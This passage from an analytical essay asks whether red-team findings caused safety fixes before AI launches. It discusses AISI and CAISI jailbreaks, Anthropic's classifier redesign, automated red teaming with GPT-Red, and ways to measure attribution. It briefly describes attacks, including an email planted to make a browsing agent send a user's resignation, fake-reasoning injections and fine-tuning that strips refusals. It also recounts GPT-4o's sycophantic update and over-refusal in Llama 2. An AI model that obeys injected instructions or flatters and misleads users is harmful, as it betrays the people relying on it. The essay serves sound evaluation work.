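The evidence that red teaming led to the patches is much stronger, although the best-known figure is less informative than it looks. The sixteen experts made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, but VentureBeat's account compared those 16 only with the 110. Before launch, OpenAI either patched the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed.

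OpenAI did not say how many fell into each group, so 16 is an upper limit on the number of these findings that led to a patch. If OpenAI patched 15, the experts' work led to substantial repairs, but if it patched one, the exercise mostly showed that the rubric was stricter than the policy.

The experts also tested early versions of the monitoring system. OpenAI's engineers were presumably still improving it and might have closed some of the gaps without any report. To rule this out, we would need to know whether each attack still worked on the newest build when the report arrived.

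AISI's findings provide something closer to that check. AISI began testing on o3 with older safeguards, and over four rounds of testing and patching it identified seven universal attacks that also worked in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's work on the new product had therefore not closed these gaps by then. OpenAI then patched all seven. It also improved its monitoring system by measuring it against a set of universal jailbreaks found by AISI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). This test set is close to a smoking gun, because OpenAI could hardly have built it without AISI's reports. Those reports very likely prompted the patches.

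It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have made the patches without AISI. AISI had unusual advantages because OpenAI shared its policy text and the monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that these advantages meant AISI could find failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. This makes it less likely that other outside testers would have found the same attacks, but OpenAI's own staff presumably had at least as much access.

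OpenAI also commissioned other testing, and reported over 5,000 hours of it across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking the agent over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. If FAR.AI had the same version as AISI, its results suggest that the seven attacks were hard to find, and so that OpenAI probably would not have made the patches without AISI. If FAR.AI had a later version, it may have found nothing worse because of the patches. OpenAI did not say which version FAR.AI had, or whether it fixed the three partial vulnerabilities.

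When OpenAI launched the agent, it promised to give AISI the updated system for further testing. The September post describes the outcome only in general terms. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, getting past the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is good evidence that the repairs as a whole worked, but it doesn't show whether each of the seven patches held. It also implies that AISI could still find universal attacks.

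### CAISI's findings came after launch

The two vulnerabilities that OpenAI fixed within one business day were very probably found too late to affect the launch. OpenAI wrote that CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built and "later red-teamed the released system". It placed the two discoveries in "ongoing probing" after that, but gave no exact date.

CAISI's findings very probably caused the fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI fixes 60% of problems this serious within one business day of a report, and that a fix already planned for that month was equally likely to arrive on any of 20 working days. The planned fix would then have had a 5% chance of arriving when it did. A fix that fast is therefore 12 times as likely if the report prompted it as if it was already planned (a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12).

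The late discovery also helps show what would have happened without CAISI. When a red team finds a flaw before launch, we never learn whether the remaining tests would have caught it. Here OpenAI's internal red team and several security organisations had already tested the product, and it still launched with both flaws. OpenAI might have found them later. But CAISI itself thought at first that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and changed its mind only after further analysis, so another tester might have noticed them and not reported them.

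It is therefore easier to show that a fix needed a finding when the finding came too late to affect the launch.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic credited government testers with a bigger change than any of the patches to ChatGPT agent. US CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of result. Anthropic patched one group of vulnerabilities and used others to improve its detection and filtering. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, "rather than simply patching this individual exploit".

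This causal claim is unusually explicit because Anthropic says that the discovery prompted the redesign and describes the alternative. If the claim is accurate, the testers influenced the form of the safeguards as well as the timing of a repair.

The public evidence that the jailbreak led to Anthropic's redesign is thinner than the evidence for OpenAI's patches. Anthropic wrote that testers found vulnerabilities "both before and after deployment" but did not date each one, so outsiders can't check whether the redesign began after the jailbreak, or whether it was a launch change at all. A redesign is also harder to match to a finding than a patch is, because engineers might have wanted a new architecture for other reasons, such as being cheaper to run or less likely to block harmless requests. The jailbreak may have been the deciding reason for a team that was already considering a redesign.

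Anthropic also gave the testers a record of vulnerabilities it had already documented, which makes it harder to tell who found what. Testers who know about these vulnerabilities can avoid reporting them again, so their reports are more likely to be new. They can also build on them, and then their findings depend partly on Anthropic's earlier work. Anthropic says that sharing such documents helped the testers concentrate on the most valuable areas, which is consistent with both possibilities.

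Other people might have found the same problems. Anthropic contrasts public bug bounties, which produce many varied reports, with specialist teams that can find complex and subtle attacks. If that is right, a change that followed a complex attack is more likely to have depended on the government testers than one that followed a simple attack. Anthropic describes the jailbreak behind the redesign as sophisticated, which modestly supports the view that the redesign depended on the testers. Anthropic reported no retest of any individual fix, and it was still using the most recent universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

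### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

When nobody confirms a repair, it remains uncertain whether the repair worked, as in AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's universal jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including when the model was working as an agent over several turns. AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final safeguards because of a configuration problem, which was in the deployed version according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

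OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore an attack that succeeded on every query, so the report very probably prompted at least some of the updates, though others may have been routine. If AISI had repeated its attack on the final version and failed, that would have been evidence that OpenAI had aimed at least one update at the reported flaw, since routine updates would be less likely to block the attack. Without that retest, we don't know whether the updates fixed the flaw.

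AISI needed only six hours to develop the attack. That ease gave OpenAI a stronger reason to act quickly, which supports the claim that AISI's report prompted the updates. But it also makes it more likely that another expert team would soon have found the flaw, which weakens the claim that the updates depended on the report.

### What makes an attribution strong

The case that red teaming caused a launch change is strongest when the finding is specific. If a report identifies one weakness in one component, readers can check whether the change fixes it, but almost any change would fit a general statement that testers found problems. The fix should also appear soon after the report and be absent from the last build before it. Otherwise, its timing is weak evidence, because engineers make many changes before a launch.

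The form of the change should match the finding as well. Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that different causes can produce the same general type of outcome but usually give it different features. A filter built in response to a red team's report will probably block the team's attack and its close variants, while one built to satisfy a lawyer will more likely follow the wording of a law or a complaint. Wang regards this as a partial solution. It works badly when two causes would produce the same features. For example, an internal test that exposed the same flaw would probably lead to the same filter.

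A retest makes the match much more certain, especially if testers run the original attack on the builds just before and just after the fix. Testing only the final product can show that the flaw is gone, but another update may have removed it.

A finding can meet all of these conditions and still have been unnecessary, because a planned internal test might have led to the same fix a few days later. The last condition is therefore that no other source of the fix is known. If an outsider knows of no other source, that is weak evidence that the finding was needed, because developers rarely publish their internal bug reports or test schedules. The evidence is much stronger if the developer has searched its earlier reports, unfinished repairs and planned tests for the same flaw and found nothing.

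## How much red teaming adds on average

Proof that one finding caused a launch change is weak evidence of how much red teaming changes launches in general. Suppose a red team reports 100 flaws, and the developer's staff would have caught and fixed 95 of them before launch anyway. Someone with full access to the company's records could prove that each of the other five reports was necessary for a fix, but those would be only five of the 100 fixes. The average doesn't settle single cases either, because it gives only a prior probability that the next finding will cause a change.

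A developer setting a testing budget needs the average, and so does a regulator deciding whether to require red teaming.

### Breaking the average into parts

We can estimate the marginal value of a typical finding by multiplying three quantities:

Value of a finding = chance that nothing else would have led to the change before launch × chance that the developer acts on the report × benefit of the fix

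Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer acts on 60% of red-team findings, that 30% of the resulting fixes would not have happened without the finding, and that a typical fix prevents 20 harmful incidents in the model's first year. If a red team makes 100 findings, the developer acts on 60 of them, and 18 of those fixes are due to the red team. Those 18 fixes prevent 360 incidents, an average of 3.6 per finding (0.30 × 0.60 × 20).

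Now suppose the developer publishes ten success stories. It acted on all ten, since otherwise they wouldn't be success stories. It probably also chose flaws that were hard to find and that mattered, so the other two figures are higher too.

| | All 100 findings | The ten published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nothing else would have led to the change | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the developer acts | 0.60 | 1.00 |
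| Incidents that a fix prevents | 20 | 40 |
| Average value of a finding, in prevented incidents | 3.6 | 20 |

Even if all ten stories are true, a reader who takes them as typical will overestimate how many incidents red teaming prevents. On these figures, the ten stories account for 200 of the 360 prevented incidents, an average of 20 each. Applying that average to all 100 findings gives 2,000 prevented incidents, more than five times the real number. A reader who also assumes that nobody else would have found the flaws will get 4,000.

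Multiplying averages is safe only if the three quantities are unrelated. Suppose half the flaws are serious and half are minor, and fixing a serious one prevents 38 incidents while fixing a minor one prevents two. The average is still 20. If serious flaws are easy to notice, the chance that nothing else would have led to a fix might be 0.10 for them and 0.50 for minor flaws. That average is still 0.30, but a finding now prevents only 1.44 incidents on average. Swapping the two chances raises this to 5.76. In Bugcrowd's records, the most severe bugs had the fewest duplicates, which is weak evidence that serious flaws are less likely than minor ones to be fixed without the finding.

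The benefit of a fix can also be smaller than it looks. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) points out that if a model and an external filter both reject the same harmful requests, using both may be no safer than using one. It recommends testing each safeguard separately as well as together. It also notes that models trained to resist attacks in a single message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation, so a fix may only move attackers to a different method.

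The formula covers only findings, so it leaves out the anticipation effect, in which engineers fix flaws because they expect a red team.

### Measurements across rounds of testing

Developers have tried to measure the benefit of red teaming by testing a model, improving it and testing it again. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this with its language model of the same name. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. Meta counted how many prompts each person wrote per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. When Meta reran the prompts that had worked in the previous round, each new version rejected 90% of them on average.

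Microsoft followed what it called a "break-fix" cycle for its small Phi-3 models. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), staff assembled safety data, trained a model on it and used benchmarks to choose a candidate. A separate red team then attacked the candidate, and staff used the benchmark and red-team results to decide what to train on next. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content, on average, in response to the red team's prompts.

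Meta's rate also fell by 75%, but the match with Microsoft's figure is a coincidence. Meta measured how quickly people could find successful prompts, and Microsoft measured how often a given set of prompts worked.

Neither fall shows what red teaming achieved alone, because the companies made other changes too. Meta trained Llama 2 on data from its red teamers, but it also used other safety data and other training methods. In a separate experiment, it trained six versions of the model on between zero and about 100,000 safety examples, with the rest of the training data unchanged. Safety scores improved a lot as Meta added examples. That is good evidence that safety training works, but Meta varied all the safety data together. A version that left out only the red teamers' examples would have come much closer to measuring their contribution.

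Microsoft's comparison is even broader, because it is between models with safety training and models without any. The 75% figure therefore includes the effect of public safety datasets, which Microsoft could have used without a red team.

The testers and their attacks can also change between rounds. The number of successful prompts per hour will fall if the best testers leave or run out of ideas, and it will rise if testers learn from earlier rounds. Rerunning old prompts avoids this problem, but a model can learn to refuse those prompts without getting much better at resisting new ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often can't show which system is safer or which attack is better, because the comparisons are between unlike things or the rates don't measure what researchers want to know.

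Resisting more attacks can also make a model less useful. As Meta added safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused more harmless requests. It refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts this way, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A fair estimate of a fix's benefit would subtract this loss in usefulness.

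### More recent measurements

Government testers measured the biggest recent improvement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, apparently describes the same comparison and gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" without mentioning that it concerns biological misuse. That omission matters because, by Davies's figures, biological jailbreaks took five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

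Davies attributes the gains to "dedicated investment from companies" in blocking some kinds of misuse. That investment probably included red teaming, but it would also have paid for new classifiers and the engineers who built them. AISI's testers may also have become more skilled over the six months, in which case comparing the times understates how much the safeguards improved.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports gains from automated red teaming. OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack its other models, then used it in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which a message in the conversation tries to override instructions with higher authority, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. This is another before-and-after comparison between models that differ in many ways. The earlier model had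 probably also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison excludes any gains from those attacks.

An experiment in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers trained a small model against each of three kinds of attacker. The first was a fixed language model that wrote attacks, the second could also test its attacks on the target and revise them, and the third kept learning as the target improved. The model trained against the third attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests it had not trained on. Because the researchers deliberately varied the attacker, better red teaming very probably caused the difference.

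This experiment compares strong red teaming with weak red teaming, though, so it doesn't measure what a developer would gain over having none. The attacks also went straight into training, with no manager deciding whether to act on them. The result therefore measures the benefit of acting on findings, but not how often developers do so.

### Which human findings could a machine replace?

Human red teamers add little by finding a flaw that the developer's own automated attacker would have found before launch. Automated attacks are also red teaming, so the marginal value of human red teamers can fall while the marginal value of red teaming as a whole rises.

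*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) shows that a method can succeed often by itself but add little to other methods. Its system, which chooses attacks from a library, succeeded 75% of the time with only techniques developed by people and 78% with only techniques proposed by a model. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. Adding the human techniques to the model's therefore raised the success rate by only four or eight percentage points, depending on which figure is right. However, a program applied these techniques, and people working directly on the target might have adapted them better.

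Comparisons of manual and automated red teaming have produced conflicting results, partly because of how researchers counted successes. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, an online red-teaming platform. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But only 5.2% of users chose to automate, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, which would explain some of the gap.

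Human testers look much better than an automated attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compared the two on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, but the researchers counted all the participants as one attacker and gave the automated attack only one run. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A large group can therefore beat a program that is much better than the group's typical member.

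GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it could test attacks first. Some of GPT-Red's lead may therefore come from its access to the target rather than greater skill.

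The contest also set the scenarios and goals in advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and a contest with fixed goals can't measure that ability.

Automated red teaming at OpenAI found attacks that people had missed. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas, its web browser, with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the update was "prompted by" a new class of attacks from its automated attacker. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

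OpenAI reported that some of the automated attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This makes it less likely that people would have prompted the same update soon. But Atlas was already public, so the update was not a launch change. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the human testers' findings the automated attacker had missed, and without that number we can't judge whether it could replace them.

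More than one group can still discover a new attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. Resistance to these attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group found the same attack at about the same time, so OpenAI would probably have learned of it without GPT-Red, though perhaps too late to use it in training GPT-5.6.

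The human findings that look easiest to replace are successful attacks with a clear goal, an automatic way to check success and many chances to try. Prompt injection through text is a good example. Findings from long conversations and images are probably harder to replace for now, because GPT-Red has had less training on them. The hardest to replace may be findings where a person notices a problem nobody had thought to test for, such as GPT-4o imitating its user's voice.

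### Warnings that changed nothing

A finding that nobody else would have made still adds nothing if the developer ignores it. OpenAI came close to such a case in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had reported before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests with a small number of users. The company had no launch test for flattery, so it had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and it went ahead.

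OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw problems with the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

OpenAI lists these testers' informal checks separately from red teaming, and the testers were trying to judge how the model felt to use rather than make it fail. They were not red teaming in the strict sense, but the company faced the same decision that follows a red-team report.

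On two of the three quantities, the warning was potentially very valuable. No other test had found a problem, so nothing else was likely to stop the launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure mattered. But OpenAI didn't act on the warning, so the warning prevented nothing before launch. It was also vague, because the testers had not explicitly flagged flattery and some were more concerned about tone and style. A short delay might therefore not have exposed the real problem.

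We need cases like this to estimate how often developers act on warnings, but we know about this one only because the launch went wrong in public. Suppose outsiders have heard of 20 warnings and the developer acted on 18 of them, or 90%. If it also ignored 40 warnings that outsiders never heard about, the true rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. OpenAI's full count for ChatGPT agent gives a better idea of the denominator. At most 16 of the biosafety experts' 179 submissions, or 9%, led to a patch.

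A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless. Some reports are false alarms, and a company that delayed a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would delay many harmless ones. So we would also want to know how many of the ignored warnings turned out to be right.

The rate can also change after a failure. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or flattery even when it can't measure them precisely and A/B tests look good, which should make it more likely to act on a similar warning. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. These should make the warning less necessary, because a test may catch the problem first.

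### Three ways to measure the effect

A developer could measure the average effect much better if it planned to do so before testing began. Three designs would help. In all of them, a dangerous finding must go immediately to the people who can fix it, even if that spoils the measurement.

Before the red team starts, staff write a **sealed list** of every flaw they know about, every fix they have planned and every test still on the calendar. An independent person keeps a dated copy that nobody can edit. When the red team finishes, reviewers compare its findings with the list. If a finding matches a known flaw with a planned fix, it was probably unnecessary. The remaining findings may have led to changes that needed the red team. The developer could also use the list of known flaws for a capture-recapture estimate.

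Staff might still have found some of the unlisted flaws before launch. To estimate how many, the developer could ask one internal group to keep testing an unrepaired copy of the model, without hearing about the red team's findings, while other engineers make the repairs. Writing the list would take a few days, and the developer would have to pay the group that keeps testing. The list has to be detailed, since a vague entry like "possible prompt injection" would match almost anything. But a detailed list of unfixed flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse.

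Ethically, the developer must keep fixing the listed flaws while the list is sealed. The red team can't see the list, so some testers will spend time rediscovering known problems. That could expose them to disturbing material for little benefit, and Ahmad and colleagues note that such work can cause psychological harm. The developer could reduce this risk by telling testers to skip the most disturbing areas it already understands well.

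People who know the schedule could predict the launch date before the red team reports and again afterwards, but the average change in their predictions wouldn't measure how much delay red teaming causes. Good forecasters already allow for the chance of bad news in their first prediction, so across many launches their revisions should cancel out even if red teaming causes long delays.

Suppose one red-team report in three reveals a serious flaw, which delays the launch from 1 June to 22 June. Before the report, the average predicted date should be 8 June. A serious finding then moves the prediction 14 days later, and each of the two clean reports moves it seven days earlier. These revisions add up to zero, so they don't show the average delay. Forecasters should therefore also predict the launch date assuming a clean report. Measured from that date, the delays are 21 days, zero and zero,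 an average of seven days.

Even this probably overstates the effect of the report. A model with a clean report is more likely to have no serious flaw, so internal tests are less likely to delay it. Forecasters could try to imagine a red team that misses a flaw the model has, but that is harder to do well.

This design takes the least time, only an hour or two from a few people for each launch. But launch dates can be commercially sensitive, and in a listed company they may affect the share price, so the developer would have to restrict who sees the forecasts. It should also keep them from the managers who set the launch date, because those managers might try to meet the prediction. The forecasters have to finish their first predictions before the report is due, because engineers can't wait for the forecasts before starting to fix a dangerous flaw.

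A developer could give every area of a product, such as email, voice, memory and file handling, the usual red teaming, then randomly choose some areas for extra testing. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in fixes before launch should come from the extra testing. A fresh team could then attack every area for the same number of hours to check whether the extra fixes had made the product harder to break.

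Suppose 10 of 20 areas get 40 extra hours of testing each. They end up with an average of five fixes, compared with three in the other areas, so the estimated effect is two fixes per area. If the standard deviation across areas is about two fixes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9. The extra testing therefore probably helped in this launch, but the developer would need to repeat the experiment over several launches to learn by how much.

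The extra work would take 400 expert hours. That is expensive for a small company, but OpenAI has reported over 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards alone. The experiment would measure the value of red teaming beyond the usual amount, because withholding the usual amount from any area would be unethical. Areas where a flaw could kill people should get full testing and be left out of the lottery.

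The rule about dangerous findings can also make the experiment underestimate what the extra red teaming achieved. If extra testing of email reveals an attack that also works on file handling, the developer has to fix both. File handling then benefits from testing it didn't receive, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. To limit the error, the developer could record which area's testers found each flaw and credit them with every fix that followed.

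## What the public record shows and leaves out

A developer can run experiments and keep sealed lists of known flaws, but outsiders have to judge a launch from the public record, most of which the developer writes or approves.

### Who writes the record

Developers write their own system cards, including the parts about what outside testers found. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI how testers' results reached the public. OpenAI said that it publishes excerpts from testers' reports or sometimes its own summary, which it shows to the testers first, and that it has "the final say" over what goes into a system card.

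Testers can also publish their own reports, within limits. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval to publish, and they treat every unreleased model as confidential, including earlier snapshots and anything those models output. One excerpt allows testers to publish noncommercial research on the released version without approval.

It is hard to show from the public record that a red-team finding caused a fix. Doing so requires comparing the model before and after the fix, and testers are allowed to publish only their results on the released model. If the fix worked, those results will show that the safeguard holds, but not what led the developer to add it.

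In one contract excerpt, most of the restrictions expire two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but those on trade secrets continue. Testers who signed that contract may now be able to say more about launches in 2024. Their accounts would be more useful to historians than to people judging a current model.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But in a report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that both OpenAI's communications team and its lawyers had to approve the text. Communications teams normally protect a company's reputation, so this one may have been concerned with more than accuracy.

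Some companies disclose even less. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said outsiders would evaluate its model but declined to name them, so nobody can ask them what they found or when.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of the public record. Published attacks can help attackers, which is why OpenAI left the specific prompt injections out of ChatGPT agent's system card. Details of training and safeguards can also help competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more outside scrutiny but accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

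Confidentiality also gives testers better access. OpenAI says nondisclosure agreements let it share non-public information, and it gives some testers models that don't refuse requests. It would probably share less with a tester who could publish everything.

However, these reasons justify hiding the attack much more than the history of the fix. Readers can judge whether a finding caused a change without seeing the prompt that exposed the flaw. They mainly need to know who reported the flaw first, whether anyone had already planned a fix, and whether the attack still worked after the change. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a red teamer filed a report on 3 March. A competitor might learn something about the development schedule, but the developer could publish the order of events without the dates, or wait to publish until it has replaced the model.

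Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. If a company hides warnings it ignored, red teaming looks more influential than it is. But a company may also hide flaws that its own staff missed and outsiders caught, and the public record then understates the need for red teaming.

### Reading a credit claim

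How strongly a developer credits red teaming for a change often depends on its wording. If red teaming "informed" a safeguard, the developer took the findings into account, but the safeguard might have been the same without them. "Contributed to" is stronger because it makes the findings one of the causes. "Prompted by" also identifies them as a cause, but neither phrase necessarily means that the change wouldn't have happened without them. "Reinforced" means that an existing safeguard became stronger, which doesn't by itself identify a cause, and "then" and "after" give only the order of events.

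In OpenAI's statement about DALL-E, Ahmad and colleagues described what testers found about "visual synonyms" and wrote that OpenAI "then reinforced the mitigations" before deployment. Taken literally, this gives only the order of events, so readers have to infer whether the findings prompted the change.

The causal claim is an inference from context. Ahmad and colleagues used the case as an example of what red teaming achieves, and they would hardly have chosen it if the fix had nothing to do with the testers. It is reasonable to conclude that the finding helped strengthen DALL-E's existing block on explicit images, but the statement doesn't establish whether the stronger block stopped the synonyms.

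Readers should also check which decision a company is explaining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote that their tests of gpt-oss "contributed to our decision to release the model". They credited the tests with helping the launch go ahead, but a reader who remembers only that safety tests contributed to a decision could easily take this as an explanation for the model's delay.

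Companies sometimes credit a change in safeguards to someone other than testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented Fable 5.1 as a step towards addressing customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Someone who knew only that the safeguards had changed might have credited a red team.

### Five facts to look for

Outsiders can check a claim that red teaming led to a change much more easily if the developer says what the flaw was, who found it first and when, what changed, and whether anyone tested it again. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released between 9 and 18 November. The accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic launches are clearer about what changed than about who was responsible.

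OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI could have seen these regressions in a red team's attacks or in a lower score on a fixed test. A fixed test is more likely, as with the regressions in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already had a section on static jailbreak evaluations. thezvi calls the problem "partly mitigated", which suggests OpenAI measured resistance again after the adjustment.

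OpenAI also made GPT-6.2's default limits on risky cybersecurity requests stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) first attributes this to OpenAI's own tests, which showed that the models could help people find and exploit software flaws. In one test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, versus 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The article then describes an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, in which the new model exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, and says that OpenAI tightened the limits "for that reason". A reader could credit either OpenAI's tests or Irregular's. Both were capability tests, like those behind the restriction of Claude Mythos, rather than attacks on the model's safeguards.

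The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reportedly blocked fewer harmless requests. TecAdmin puts the reduction at about 55%. Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports Anthropic's claim that the cyber and biology safeguards were still as robust as those of Fable 5.1. These accounts do not attribute the change to any particular finding.

| Fact | GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries | GPT-6.2's cyber limits | Fable 5.2's safeguards |
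|---|---|---|---|
| What the problem was | Less resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra | More skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Blocks on legitimate requests |
| Who found it first | Probably OpenAI, through its own tests | OpenAI or Irregular | Unclear, though customers had given feedback on earlier safeguards |
| When | Before the adjustment, no date given | Before launch, no date given | No date given |
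| What changed | Refusal boundaries for high-risk requests | Stricter default limits | About 55% fewer such blocks |
| Whether anyone retested | Apparently | OpenAI found the models less useful for permitted cyber work | Apparently, since Anthropic compared robustness with Fable 5.1 |

Closely spaced releases and late documentation can also make it harder to attribute Google's launch decisions to red teaming. Google released three Gemini 4 models within nine days in November, so anyone crediting a red-team finding would need to know which of them the testers had access to. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, so outsiders had no card to check until then.

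Some features of recent cards help with attribution. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections for alignment findings from AISI and Apollo, which makes it easier to see who found what, though it doesn't show who found it first. The GPT-6.2 card has a change log. If the log records edits to the card, readers can see whether OpenAI later revised its account, but they would still need a log of changes to the model.

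A developer could give all five facts in a few sentences. For example, it might write in a card that an outside red teamer reported on 3 March that instructions hidden in calendar invitations could make an assistant forward private emails. Nobody at the company had logged the flaw, and no planned test covered it. Engineers added a filter on 6 March, after which the original attack and 40 new variants failed. This example is invented, but a real entry like it would be strong evidence that the finding caused the fix, and it would give attackers little help.

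### The gpt-oss record

OpenAI and its reviewers published an unusually full record of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, but the record doesn't explain why the model was late.

OpenAI postponed the launch twice. In June, Altman said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* notes that he never explained what it was. It sounds like a product improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that.

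The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports on the second delay, in July. Altman said that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that the model "can't be deprecated", since OpenAI cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. The delay was certainly a change to the launch, because Altman stated the earlier plan, but he named no finding as the reason for it.

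OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. On most tests, both versions remained below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level.

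METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve the tests or add new ones. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

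In its model card, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. The card explains why OpenAI declined the other three urgent ones:

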